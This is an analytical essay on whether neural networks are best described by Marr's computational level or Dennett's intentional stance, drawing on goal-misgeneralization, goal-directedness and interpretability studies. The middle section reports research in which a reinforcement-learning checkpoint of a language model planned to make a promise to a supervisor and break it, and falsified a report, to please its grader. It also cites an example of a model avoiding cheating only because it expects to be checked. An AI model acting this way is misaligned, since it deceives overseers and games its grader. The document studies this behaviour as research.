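MacDermott and colleagues also computed scores in CliffWorld, a grid in which a walker must reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. The score with respect to the reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2 as the policy's share of exploratory moves rose from 10% to 50%. In another experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies succeed. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its path better.

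They rule out utility functions tailored to the behavior by letting U depend only on the effects of actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. An observer would have to measure some effect of that text.

MacDermott and colleagues' score compares the agent description only with random guessing, which is easy to beat. A toy car wired to turn towards the smell of cheese would get the maximum score of 0.69, although a description of its wiring predicts everything it does. Orseau and colleagues' method would at least compare the goal with the wiring. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that their score covers only the situations a system meets, and suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from those that merely fit the behaviour.

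None of these researchers directly compared an agent description with a full computational-level account of what the network computes and why. In a fixed environment, the two would often predict the same behavior. For example, "it wants the cheese and can see where the cheese is" predicts the same movements as "it computes the direction of the cheese, which suits an animal that needs food".

### Does a language model try its best?

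A poor chess player may want to win as much as a good one, so bad results can reflect a lack of skill instead of a lack of desire. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They measured how far a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal in its prompt:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model could achieve by fully using its abilities. Even a weak model scores 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

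The models worked in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading contained a random error. In one task it had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To estimate R*, the researchers separately asked the model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers averaged 18 and the model's averaged 17, the model would score two-thirds.

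Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, a fifth of the model's actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which newer models have since replaced. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to measure blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that it is unclear whether they fell short. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead with a poor design.

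Encouragement made only a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its abilities.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers gave them a tower that kept falling down and watched how persistently they rebuilt it. Persistence in one task therefore helps predict care in another, which is the study's best evidence that it is useful to describe the models by how strongly they pursue a goal.

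The shortfall is harder to interpret. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once might be pursuing that aim very well. In Marr's terms, it might be computing a function that balances accuracy against speed. The score can't distinguish these possibilities from a weak desire to build a good tower, because it compares the model's behaviour only with random behaviour and with the best the model can do.

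### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid in text form and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on grids seven squares wide and 79 per cent of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this if the model was heading for the goal rather than following a general habit, such as moving right.

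The researchers then put a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time.

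The goal in the prompt doesn't predict these detours. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could add a desire for keys to the agent description after seeing the detours, but someone who knew about the training text might have guessed them beforehand, so a what-and-why account based on that text has the advantage here.

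Some of the model's mistakes may be sensible moves based on false beliefs about the grid. The researchers trained a small separate network to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. But 87 per cent of all its moves fitted the real grid and only 83 per cent fitted the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction is only a rough guide to what the model was acting on.

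### Language models with memory and plans

A language model on its own cannot carry information from one conversation to the next. Developers can change this by putting the model inside a larger program that stores memories, makes plans and carries out actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call such a system a language agent and argue that the case for attributing beliefs and desires to it is much stronger than for the model alone.

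Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program then records in ordinary English what the inhabitant observes. It uses a version of GPT-3.5 to rate the importance of these memories, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the next day, which it can revise as things happen.

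One inhabitant, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them all, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little except the party unites these many conversations. If so, the inhabitant meets Bennett's unity condition.

The added parts also help with two problems chatbots had. A stored memory can outlast a conversation, so a belief can too. The desire is in the file before the inhabitant acts, so an observer doesn't have to choose one to fit its behaviour. We can also change the belief or the desire separately, as we could with the spam filter's probability and cost ratio. If we deleted the party from the file, we would expect the invitations to stop, and we could check whether they did.

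Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires according to both interpretationism and theories that define these states by how a system is disposed to act. They note, however, that interpretationists such as Dennett require the intentional description to explain a system better than describing it as a physical object or an artefact would. A language agent can be described unusually well as an artefact. The program puts a goal, such as holding a party, into a prompt, and the model writes what someone with that goal would do. But to predict what the model will write, we still have to work out how a person who wanted to hold a party would go about it, so the crucial step in this description relies on the intentional stance.

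Critics doubt that the model at the centre has any beliefs for the program to use, since its answers can change with the prompt and may merely be statistically likely responses to it. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, List (2025) replies in *Can AI systems have free will?* that training a system to predict text could give it states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether a given model has such states is then largely an empirical question.

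List also revises Dennett's standard by treating the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than its definition, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. The evidence is strongest when we can't adequately explain the system's behaviour without the stance.

A file of stored goals answers part of the critics' objection, since the file stays the same even when the model's answers vary. But "you want to hold a party" works as a desire only to the extent that the model acts on it. The experiments with blocks and keys suggest that a goal in a prompt only partly guides a model's behaviour. An observer who reads the file can expect the host to send invitations, but may not foresee that it will skimp on the preparations or get distracted by something that looks important in a game.

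## Can the two descriptions of one network disagree?

Two descriptions of a network disagree if both fit everything the network has done so far but predict different behaviour in a new case. The new case may be an input that nobody has tried, or a familiar input after someone has changed the network or its surroundings.

Under this definition, two descriptions don't disagree if they predict the same outputs. The spam filter's two sets of beliefs and costs, for example, led to the same flag for every message. Two descriptions also don't disagree if one of them makes no prediction about the new case. The observer has to settle both descriptions before looking at the result.

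### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. In the original version, a character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so a network can train on a huge number of different ones.

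In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on levels of this kind, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The networks learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place and changed nothing else. The networks still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

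*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures from a later version of the experiment. After training on 100,000 levels, a network collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The network didn't seek out the coin, and kept moving to the right, past it. A character running to the right will bump into many coins on the way, and the network's small lead over the baseline could have come from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

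Before anyone moved the coin, an observer could have described the network in at least four ways:

| Description | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| It computes the moves that collect the coin | Runs right and takes the coin | Goes to the coin |
| It computes the moves that take the character right | Runs right and takes the coin | Runs past the coin |
| It wants the coin | Runs right and takes the coin | Goes to the coin |
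| It wants to get to the right | Runs right and takes the coin | Runs past the coin |

In the top row, the computational-level description comes from the training objective. The "what" is the policy that collects the most reward, and the "why" is that the coin is the only source of reward. An observer taking the intentional stance might say that the network wants to get to the right. The two accounts give the same predictions on every training level but different ones once the coin moves, and then the intentional account is correct.

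The conflict disappears if we base the computational-level description on the mapping the network learned instead of on the training objective. "It computes the moves that take the character right" and "it wants to get to the right" then predict the same run in both kinds of game level.

Both Marr's and Dennett's vocabularies can describe either what the designers trained the network to do or what it in fact does. In CoinRun, the disagreement was between those two descriptions, so the choice of vocabulary did not determine which prediction was right. An observer who followed Dennett's recipe before the test would have asked what the network ought to want. Because its designers rewarded it only for coins, the natural answer was the coin, and that prediction would have failed along with the objective-based one.

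The learned mapping can't be wrong, but, as with the wolf classifier, nobody could have written it down from the training examples alone. Someone had to guess that the network was heading to the right rather than to the coin, and then move the coin to test this.

The test also separates the two halves of Marr's account, which are what the network computes and why that function is appropriate to the task. Running right was appropriate in the training levels because it always led to the coin. When the coin is moved, the network still computes the same function, but the function is no longer appropriate.

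A little variety in training greatly reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the networks became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find them anywhere. In such levels, running to the end and collecting the coin earn different rewards, so training can favour collecting the coin.

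### Through the wall

Moving the coin does not show exactly what the network was heading for instead. In training, the coin always lay beside a wall at the end of the level, so "it wants to reach the wall" also fits both the training levels and the run past the moved coin.

Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. A network that wanted to reach the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through it. The character reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and continued right.

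The critic, the part of the system that estimated future reward during training, fits a different goal. It rated positions just beside the wall highest, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its ratings. An observer who inferred the network's desires from the critic would have predicted that the character would stop at the wall. One training run therefore produced an actor that fits "go right" and a critic that fits "reach the wall", although training rewarded neither goal.

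Another of their games shows that the reward may do little to determine which goal or function correctly describes a network. A network learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. "It wants the line" and "it wants the yellow thing" had both fitted the training perfectly, as had the two corresponding functions.

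### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A similar ambiguity arises when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually an automatic process, scores the model's answers. The model might try to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. It acts the same in either case as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that sees it could cheat on a programming task by writing code that merely passes the tests. It reasons that a grader would probably notice, so it solves the task properly. It has behaved as its developers intended, but they may not be able to rely on it when it thinks nobody is checking.

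Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt might not work, because the model might not believe the statement or might recognise a test. When they tried such a prompt on GPT-5.5, it treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

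They therefore put the belief into the model's weights, by a method called synthetic document finetuning:

1. They described a fictional world in which, for example, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty.
2. A language model turned each party's preferences into thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. They trained one copy of the model to predict this text, and a second copy to predict documents in which the two parties' preferences were swapped.
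4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents describe what each party prefers and never how AI models behave, so the model can't pass the test just by imitating characters in the text. Giving the parties opposite preferences also solves a problem from early trials. If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too and adopt the style to please them.

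The researchers applied this to saved copies, called checkpoints, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. It broke the promise at these rates:

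| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For their main comparisons, Højmark and colleagues measure the effect in log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. If R is the rate of some behaviour, the gap is

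log [R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log [R₂ / (1 − R₂)],

where R₁ is the rate when the grader favours the behaviour and the other party opposes it, and R₂ is the rate when they swap. For the promise, the gap comes to about 0.75 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. In plain odds, the belief about the grader roughly doubled the early model's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late model's odds by nearly 70.

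In one transcript from late in training, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model wrote that OpenAI's leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest refusal, concluded that the tests would fail, and planned to make the promise and break it. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

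The late checkpoint might just have absorbed the documents better. To check this, the researchers ran a larger experiment on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws. Over four checkpoints and 14 programming tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew, while the gaps between the other three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at learning from the documents, those gaps should have grown too. However, the grader's gap grew unevenly, and the evidence for growth was mixed on two of the four main tests.

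The method has weaknesses. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much less common, so they did more than change a belief about the grader. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to how that model was trained. They may be right, but the validation was still only partly successful.

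The result also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because it was one person's course project on a different model.

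### Why a bare function does not suggest this test

Several descriptions fitted the late o3 checkpoint before anyone showed it the documents, and they lead to different expectations:

- "It produces the answers that the real grader scores highly" gives no reason to expect a change, since the documents are fictional and the real grader is the same as before.
- "It wants to do what its developers intend" predicts that the model will follow the leadership's preferences.
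- "It wants a high score from its grader" predicts that it will follow the preferences that the documents ascribe to the grader.
- The learned mapping, stated only as a list of outputs for each prompt, makes no prediction. Finetuning changes the weights and so replaces the mapping with another one, and the old list doesn't determine the new one.

The late checkpoint's rates best fit the description in terms of the grader. The test also came from a description in terms of beliefs and desires. Such a description attributes an action to a belief and a desire that can vary separately, so it suggests changing the belief, leaving the desire alone and seeing whether the action changes accordingly. A function from prompts to answers has no part that corresponds to the belief, so someone working only with the function would have no reason to try this.

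A defender of Marr could add the missing part, which is what the model has learned about the grader's preferences. Call this b. The function is then g(prompt, b), the answer that would score best if b were true. This account also predicts the late checkpoint's behaviour, and it includes a "why", since answers of this kind earned high rewards in training. But b now functions as a belief and the high score as a desire, so the two accounts agree again, as they did about Dennett's chess computer.

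### What varied training should produce

Varied training helped the game-playing networks because it separated the coin from the end of the level. But a toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds. A habit that works in only one environment starts with 1,000 times the weight of a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If 12 rounds all use the same environment, both weights double 12 times and the habit stays 1,000 times ahead. If the 12 rounds use different environments, each with its own habit, every habit doubles once while the general strategy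 doubles 12 times. The general strategy's weight grows by a factor of 4,096 and ends up about twice that of any habit.

The general strategy keeps its advantage only if what the model learns about pleasing graders in one environment carries over to the others.

Researchers would have to measure real training runs to find out whether this happens. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for such measurements. It describes the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and they hope it will help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

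The grader gives the reward in training, so varied tasks can't separate pleasing the grader from earning reward, as they can separate reaching a coin from reaching a wall. Højmark and colleagues make the related argument that a wider range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking. "It wants reward" was a doubtful description of a game-player with frozen weights, because the reward played no part in its choice of moves. If the toy model is right, that description should be more accurate for models that know about graders and train on many different tasks.

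### Mistakes

Someone using Marr's scheme treats a network's mistake as a departure from a function, and has to say which function. A network never departs from its own learned mapping, so the character running past the coin does nothing wrong by that standard, though it does depart from the function that would collect the most reward. Marr would look for the cause at the algorithmic or implementation level, without attributing beliefs to the network.

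Someone taking the intentional stance has to choose between a false belief, a different desire and a lapse of rationality. Another game from Langosco and colleagues shows how hard the choice can be. A character collects keys in a maze and uses each key to open one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

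We could say that the network wants keys for their own sake, which would explain why it collects useless ones. To explain why it tries to reach the corner, we would also have to say that it falsely believes the displayed keys are in the maze. But these networks are feedforward, so they carry no memory from one moment to the next, and their weights don't change after training. Repeated failures to reach the corner therefore can't correct the supposed belief. The description "it moves towards anything that looks like a key" predicts the same mistake without implying that the network will learn from it.

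Researchers can sometimes distinguish a different goal from a loss of skill. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau's comparison of agents and devices to the paths of two policies that failed to reach the goal in a small maze. One policy went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the comparison gave it a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent. The other had memorised its route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and its probability was about 7 per cent.

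### Stich's objection to ideal rationality

Stich argues that Dennett can't properly describe a lapse of rationality. An intentional system is ideally rational by definition, so it has no contradictory beliefs and believes everything that follows from its beliefs. But a person can make mistakes, as when an astronaut puts a spacecraft into a spin after forgetting to allow for an asteroid visible through the window. We explain such mistakes by saying what the person believed and failed to work out, and Stich thinks we would lose these explanations if we adopted Dennett's notion of belief.

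Dennett says that when a prediction fails, we first look for missing information or unexpected goals. Stich replies with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him the wrong change for a quarter. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to steal two cents.

Dennett insisted on rationality because we can't predict what a creature will do without assuming it. If we say that a creature has certain beliefs but don't assume that it also believes what follows from them, we can't rule out its doing something utterly stupid. In a later reply that Stich quotes, Dennett added that any evidence that someone holds one of two contradictory beliefs is also evidence that they don't hold the other.

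Dennett answered at greater length in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981). He denied that being rational means believing every consequence of one's beliefs or never contradicting oneself. He also argued that when people make mistakes like the boy's, there may be no definite answer to exactly what they believe, and that we need the design stance to explain the mistake.

This reply deals well with the boy. "He isn't good at sums" describes a limit on how well he calculates, not a belief or a desire. We can also test it. If he thought a quarter was worth 23 cents, he would say so when asked, and he would make the same mistake on easy sums. If he wanted to cheat, his mistakes would always be in his own favour. If he is bad at sums, he should get the easy ones right and make mistakes in both directions on the hard ones.

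But Stich also argues, more importantly for neural networks, that we ascribe beliefs by putting ourselves in the other person's position, so we easily tolerate mistakes we can imagine making. One of his characters, Otto, has memorised the instruction to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto sees the light, is paying attention, and says it never occurred to him to give the order. We wouldn't accept this excuse, because we can't imagine making such a mistake ourselves, and we would look for a hidden motive instead.

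Many mistakes that networks make are like Otto's. GPT-4 could often decode a cipher with a shift of 13 but hardly ever one with a shift of 12, and few people can imagine being like that. Someone who relied on imagination might conclude that the model was hiding its ability. But McCoy and colleagues had predicted such differences from how common each task is in text. For mistakes of this kind, an account of the function and the training data is a better guide than imagination.

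Dennett could also argue that natural selection makes creatures mostly rational, so mistakes should be rare. Stich objects that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may benefit from avoiding every food that looks similar, even if most of those foods are harmless. The objection is at least as strong for trained networks, because training rewards outputs. The CoinRun networks earned high rewards on thousands of levels without learning to look for the coin.

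Marr's ideal function also leaves out mistakes, so Stich's objection partly applies to him. But when mistakes are common, we can still say that a device adds and separately list the numbers it fails on. It is harder to keep ascribing a belief, because the evidence for it is that the system acts in ways the belief would make sensible, and each mistake removes some of that evidence.

The table lists the main kinds of disagreement, with an observation that would help to settle each one.

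| Point of disagreement | Predictions | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network do what the objective rewards, or something that merely went with it in training? | It goes to the coin, or it runs past. | Separate the two, by moving the coin. |
| Which of two goals does it have, if both fit the training? | It stops at the wall, or it goes through. | Make a case in which the goals require different actions. |
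| Does it try to please its grader or its developers? | It follows one party's preferences or the other's. | Teach it that the two parties want opposite things. |
| Is a mistake due to a false belief or a fixed response? | Better information corrects the mistake and related actions, or the mistake continues. | Supply the information in a form the network can use. |
| Is a mistake due to a different desire or a lack of skill? | The mistake persists on easy tasks and serves the same end, or it disappears. | Make the task easier. |

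## Can evidence from inside the network decide between them?

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network (the number each node produces for a given input) and change any of them while the network runs. Marr's computational level and Dennett's intentional stance both leave out the mechanism, so it isn't obvious that anything found inside the network could be evidence against either description.

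Stich argued in 1988 that evidence from inside a network could count against Dennett's description. Psychologists had recently begun to use small neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism, and Stich saw three possible outcomes. Older theories, which explain thought by sentence-like states in the head, might prove better than the network theories, and then those states would be real beliefs. The network theories might prove better but also explain the older ones, as physics explains parts of chemistry, and beliefs would again be real inner states. Or the network theories might prove better without explaining the older ones, in which case there would be no beliefs.

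Dennett wanted a milder realism, in which beliefs are real because ascribing them predicts behaviour, whatever is in the head. Stich rejected this view because many discredited theories also made fairly good predictions, and people can keep using a term without believing in what it names, as an atheist can with the legal phrase "act of God".

### A network with no separate place for each belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a network to show what the absence of beliefs might look like. They think everyday psychology treats each belief or desire as a separate state, which can cause an action while others play no part. If Alice goes to her office wanting to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, we assume that either desire or both may have caused her to go, and that there is a fact about which did.

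The network had 16 input units, four hidden units (the nodes between input and output) and one output unit. It learned to classify 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It also correctly classified two statements that were not in its training data, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs".

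The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra statement about fish eggs. If each belief were a separate state, we might expect to find that one somewhere in the second network. Each answer depends on many weights, each of which also affects many other answers. So, on their view, it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its belief about dogs' fur when it judged a statement about cats.

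Two networks trained separately on identical statements can also end up with very different weights, which weakens the comparison. But the point about shared weights doesn't depend on that comparison. Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if human memory works like their networks, people have no beliefs. They conceded that the networks might store each statement separately in some way nobody had noticed, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine the argument.

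A computational-level description of the network holds whether or not it stores each statement in a separate place, because in both cases the network maps true statements to high outputs and false ones to low outputs.

### Patterns without matching parts

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defended the position that Stich had ruled out. It starts with a picture of 900 dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, so the rows together form black bars, but a few of the dots are wrong. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes fewer bits. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so listing nine exceptions takes only about 90. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

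Dennett then produces nearly the same bars in another way. He scatters black dots around five centres, thickly in the middle and thinly at the edges. A program repeatedly picks three dots in a vertical line at random and gives all three the colour of the majority. Sharp bars gradually appear, although the program contains no rule about tens. Someone who predicts the next dot from "ten black, ten white" will do well with either picture, but only the first was made by a process that includes a step matching that rule.

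Dennett thinks that beliefs may be like the second set of bars. Many small processes, none of which is a belief, could together produce behaviour that fits a tidy set of beliefs and desires. He and the philosopher Paul Churchland suggest that some of the tidiness comes from language, because people have to put what is going on in their heads into separate words. The suggestion applies especially to language models, whose outputs are all words or parts of words.

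Stich could still object that astrology finds patterns too. Dennett answers that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but never by betting on them, whereas anyone can profit by predicting that a person will duck a flying brick. That deals with astrology, but not with discredited theories that did predict well. For those, he has to rely on the claim that a replacement must also be usable. Neuroscience might predict more than folk psychology, but if its descriptions are almost as long as a full list of brain events, people will have little reason to switch.

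The disagreement is about what a belief is. Ramsey and colleagues assume that a belief is a separate inner cause, in which case evidence from inside a network can show that the network has no beliefs. If a belief is instead a pattern in what the network does, only failed predictions or a better description can show that it has none.

Dennett accepts that, on his view, two observers, Brown and Jones, may ascribe different sets of beliefs to a woman called Ella and both predict her well over the years, yet disagree about some important decision. If Brown is right about that decision, Jones can count it among the errors he expected, as Brown does with his own failures. Looking inside Ella's head just beforehand would have favoured Brown's prediction, but Dennett replies that this means giving up the intentional stance for a far more laborious one. His reply is weaker for neural networks because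 their activations are already available, and an observer who can easily check an inner state has less reason to dismiss a wrong prediction as noise.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how they process information. His example is a machine that stores every sensible hour-long conversation, written out in advance by its programmers. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Its replies are as good as a person's, but it produces them only by looking them up.

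A machine and a thinker who would give the same replies have the same description at Marr's computational level, because they compute the same function from conversations to replies, and it suits the task of conversing equally well in both. Marr would put the difference between them at the algorithmic level.

The intentional stance doesn't separate them either. If the machine has said that it dislikes opera, we can predict that it will turn down a ticket. By the standard Dennett set in 1981, the machine is a believer in the fullest sense. By the standard of *Real Patterns*, its replies contain a real pattern, since "it dislikes opera" is much shorter than a list of the replies that fit. Block's example shows that these predictions would succeed even if only the programmers had thought about opera.

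A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build the lookup-table machine. If the judge had only 100 sensible things to say at each of 40 turns, the table would need 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real network that converses well must be using a more compact method. This is a good reason to think that a whole language model isn't a lookup table, but a model can still have memorised its answers on a narrow subject, as it must for the birthdays of public figures.

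Editing the machine's mechanism would reveal that it relies on a table of stored replies. If someone changed one reply so that the machine named Lyon as the capital of France, its other conversations about France would stay the same. A person who came to believe that Lyon was the capital would also give different directions to the French parliament. The machine and the person respond identically to every input before such an internal change but not after it, and neither Marr's function nor Dennett's predictions cover these changes.

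### Reading beliefs from activations

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to describe what happens inside AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

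Finding which concepts are active in a network isn't enough to show what it believes or wants. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may represent killing humans or not killing them. Even if we found a complete proposition, the system could be expecting it to be true, aiming to make it true or merely supposing it.

One method Chalmers assesses is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes that could predict from its activations what was on each square, such as a black piece on e4. This shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it. So the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black piece to the pattern for a white one, and the network's moves changed to match a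 board with a white piece there.

Chalmers thinks the two results together make a stronger case that the network represents the board. They match two conditions philosophers often place on representation: a state should carry information about something, and the system should use that information. Dennett's approach relies on behaviour alone, so it would not have identified which activations to change.

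Probing has serious limits. Researchers need a separate probe for each proposition, and they must already know when the proposition is true, which is easy for an Othello board but hard for most of what a chatbot discusses. A newer kind of probe can combine a name and a country into a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only in small artificial worlds. Probes are also designed to detect belief-like states, so a probe for the pieces on the board doesn't show whether the network is trying to win or only to make legal moves.

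Chalmers also discusses an experiment by Meng and colleagues that bears on what Ramsey and colleagues conceded. Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-J, an older language model, stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They found that one of its middle layers mattered most, and adjusted that layer so that the model put the tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. One edit affected several answers, so the model doesn't store facts as Block's table does. But it also lacks the single, separate belief that Ramsey and colleagues were looking for, because changing such a belief should have changed the answers in both directions.

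### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Researchers can also start from a proposed algorithm and ask whether the network carries it out, which is a question about Marr's middle level. As Davies and Khakzar warned, the answer is informative only if someone has said what the network's numbers stand for.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a precise test. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable gets its value from others by a fixed rule. A translation τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second translation ω turns changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if, for every permitted change i,

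τ(Run(network after change i)) = Run(algorithm after change ω(i)).

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that.

The example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to judge whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two squares and two smiles, because the items match within each pair. The answer is also "yes" for a square with a diamond and a smile with a frown, because the items differ within each pair. The proposed algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results.

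Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that does this. Write 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown, and call the two faces x₃ and x₄. Two hidden units compute max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). If the faces match, both units are 0, and if they differ, one of them is 1. To test whether these units carry the comparison of the faces, we can copy their values from one run into another:

| Run | Shapes | Faces | Face units | Answer |
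|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | square, diamond | smile, smile | 0, 0 | no |
| B | square, square | smile, frown | 1, 0 | no |
| A, with the face units from B | square, diamond | smile, smile | 1, 0 | yes |

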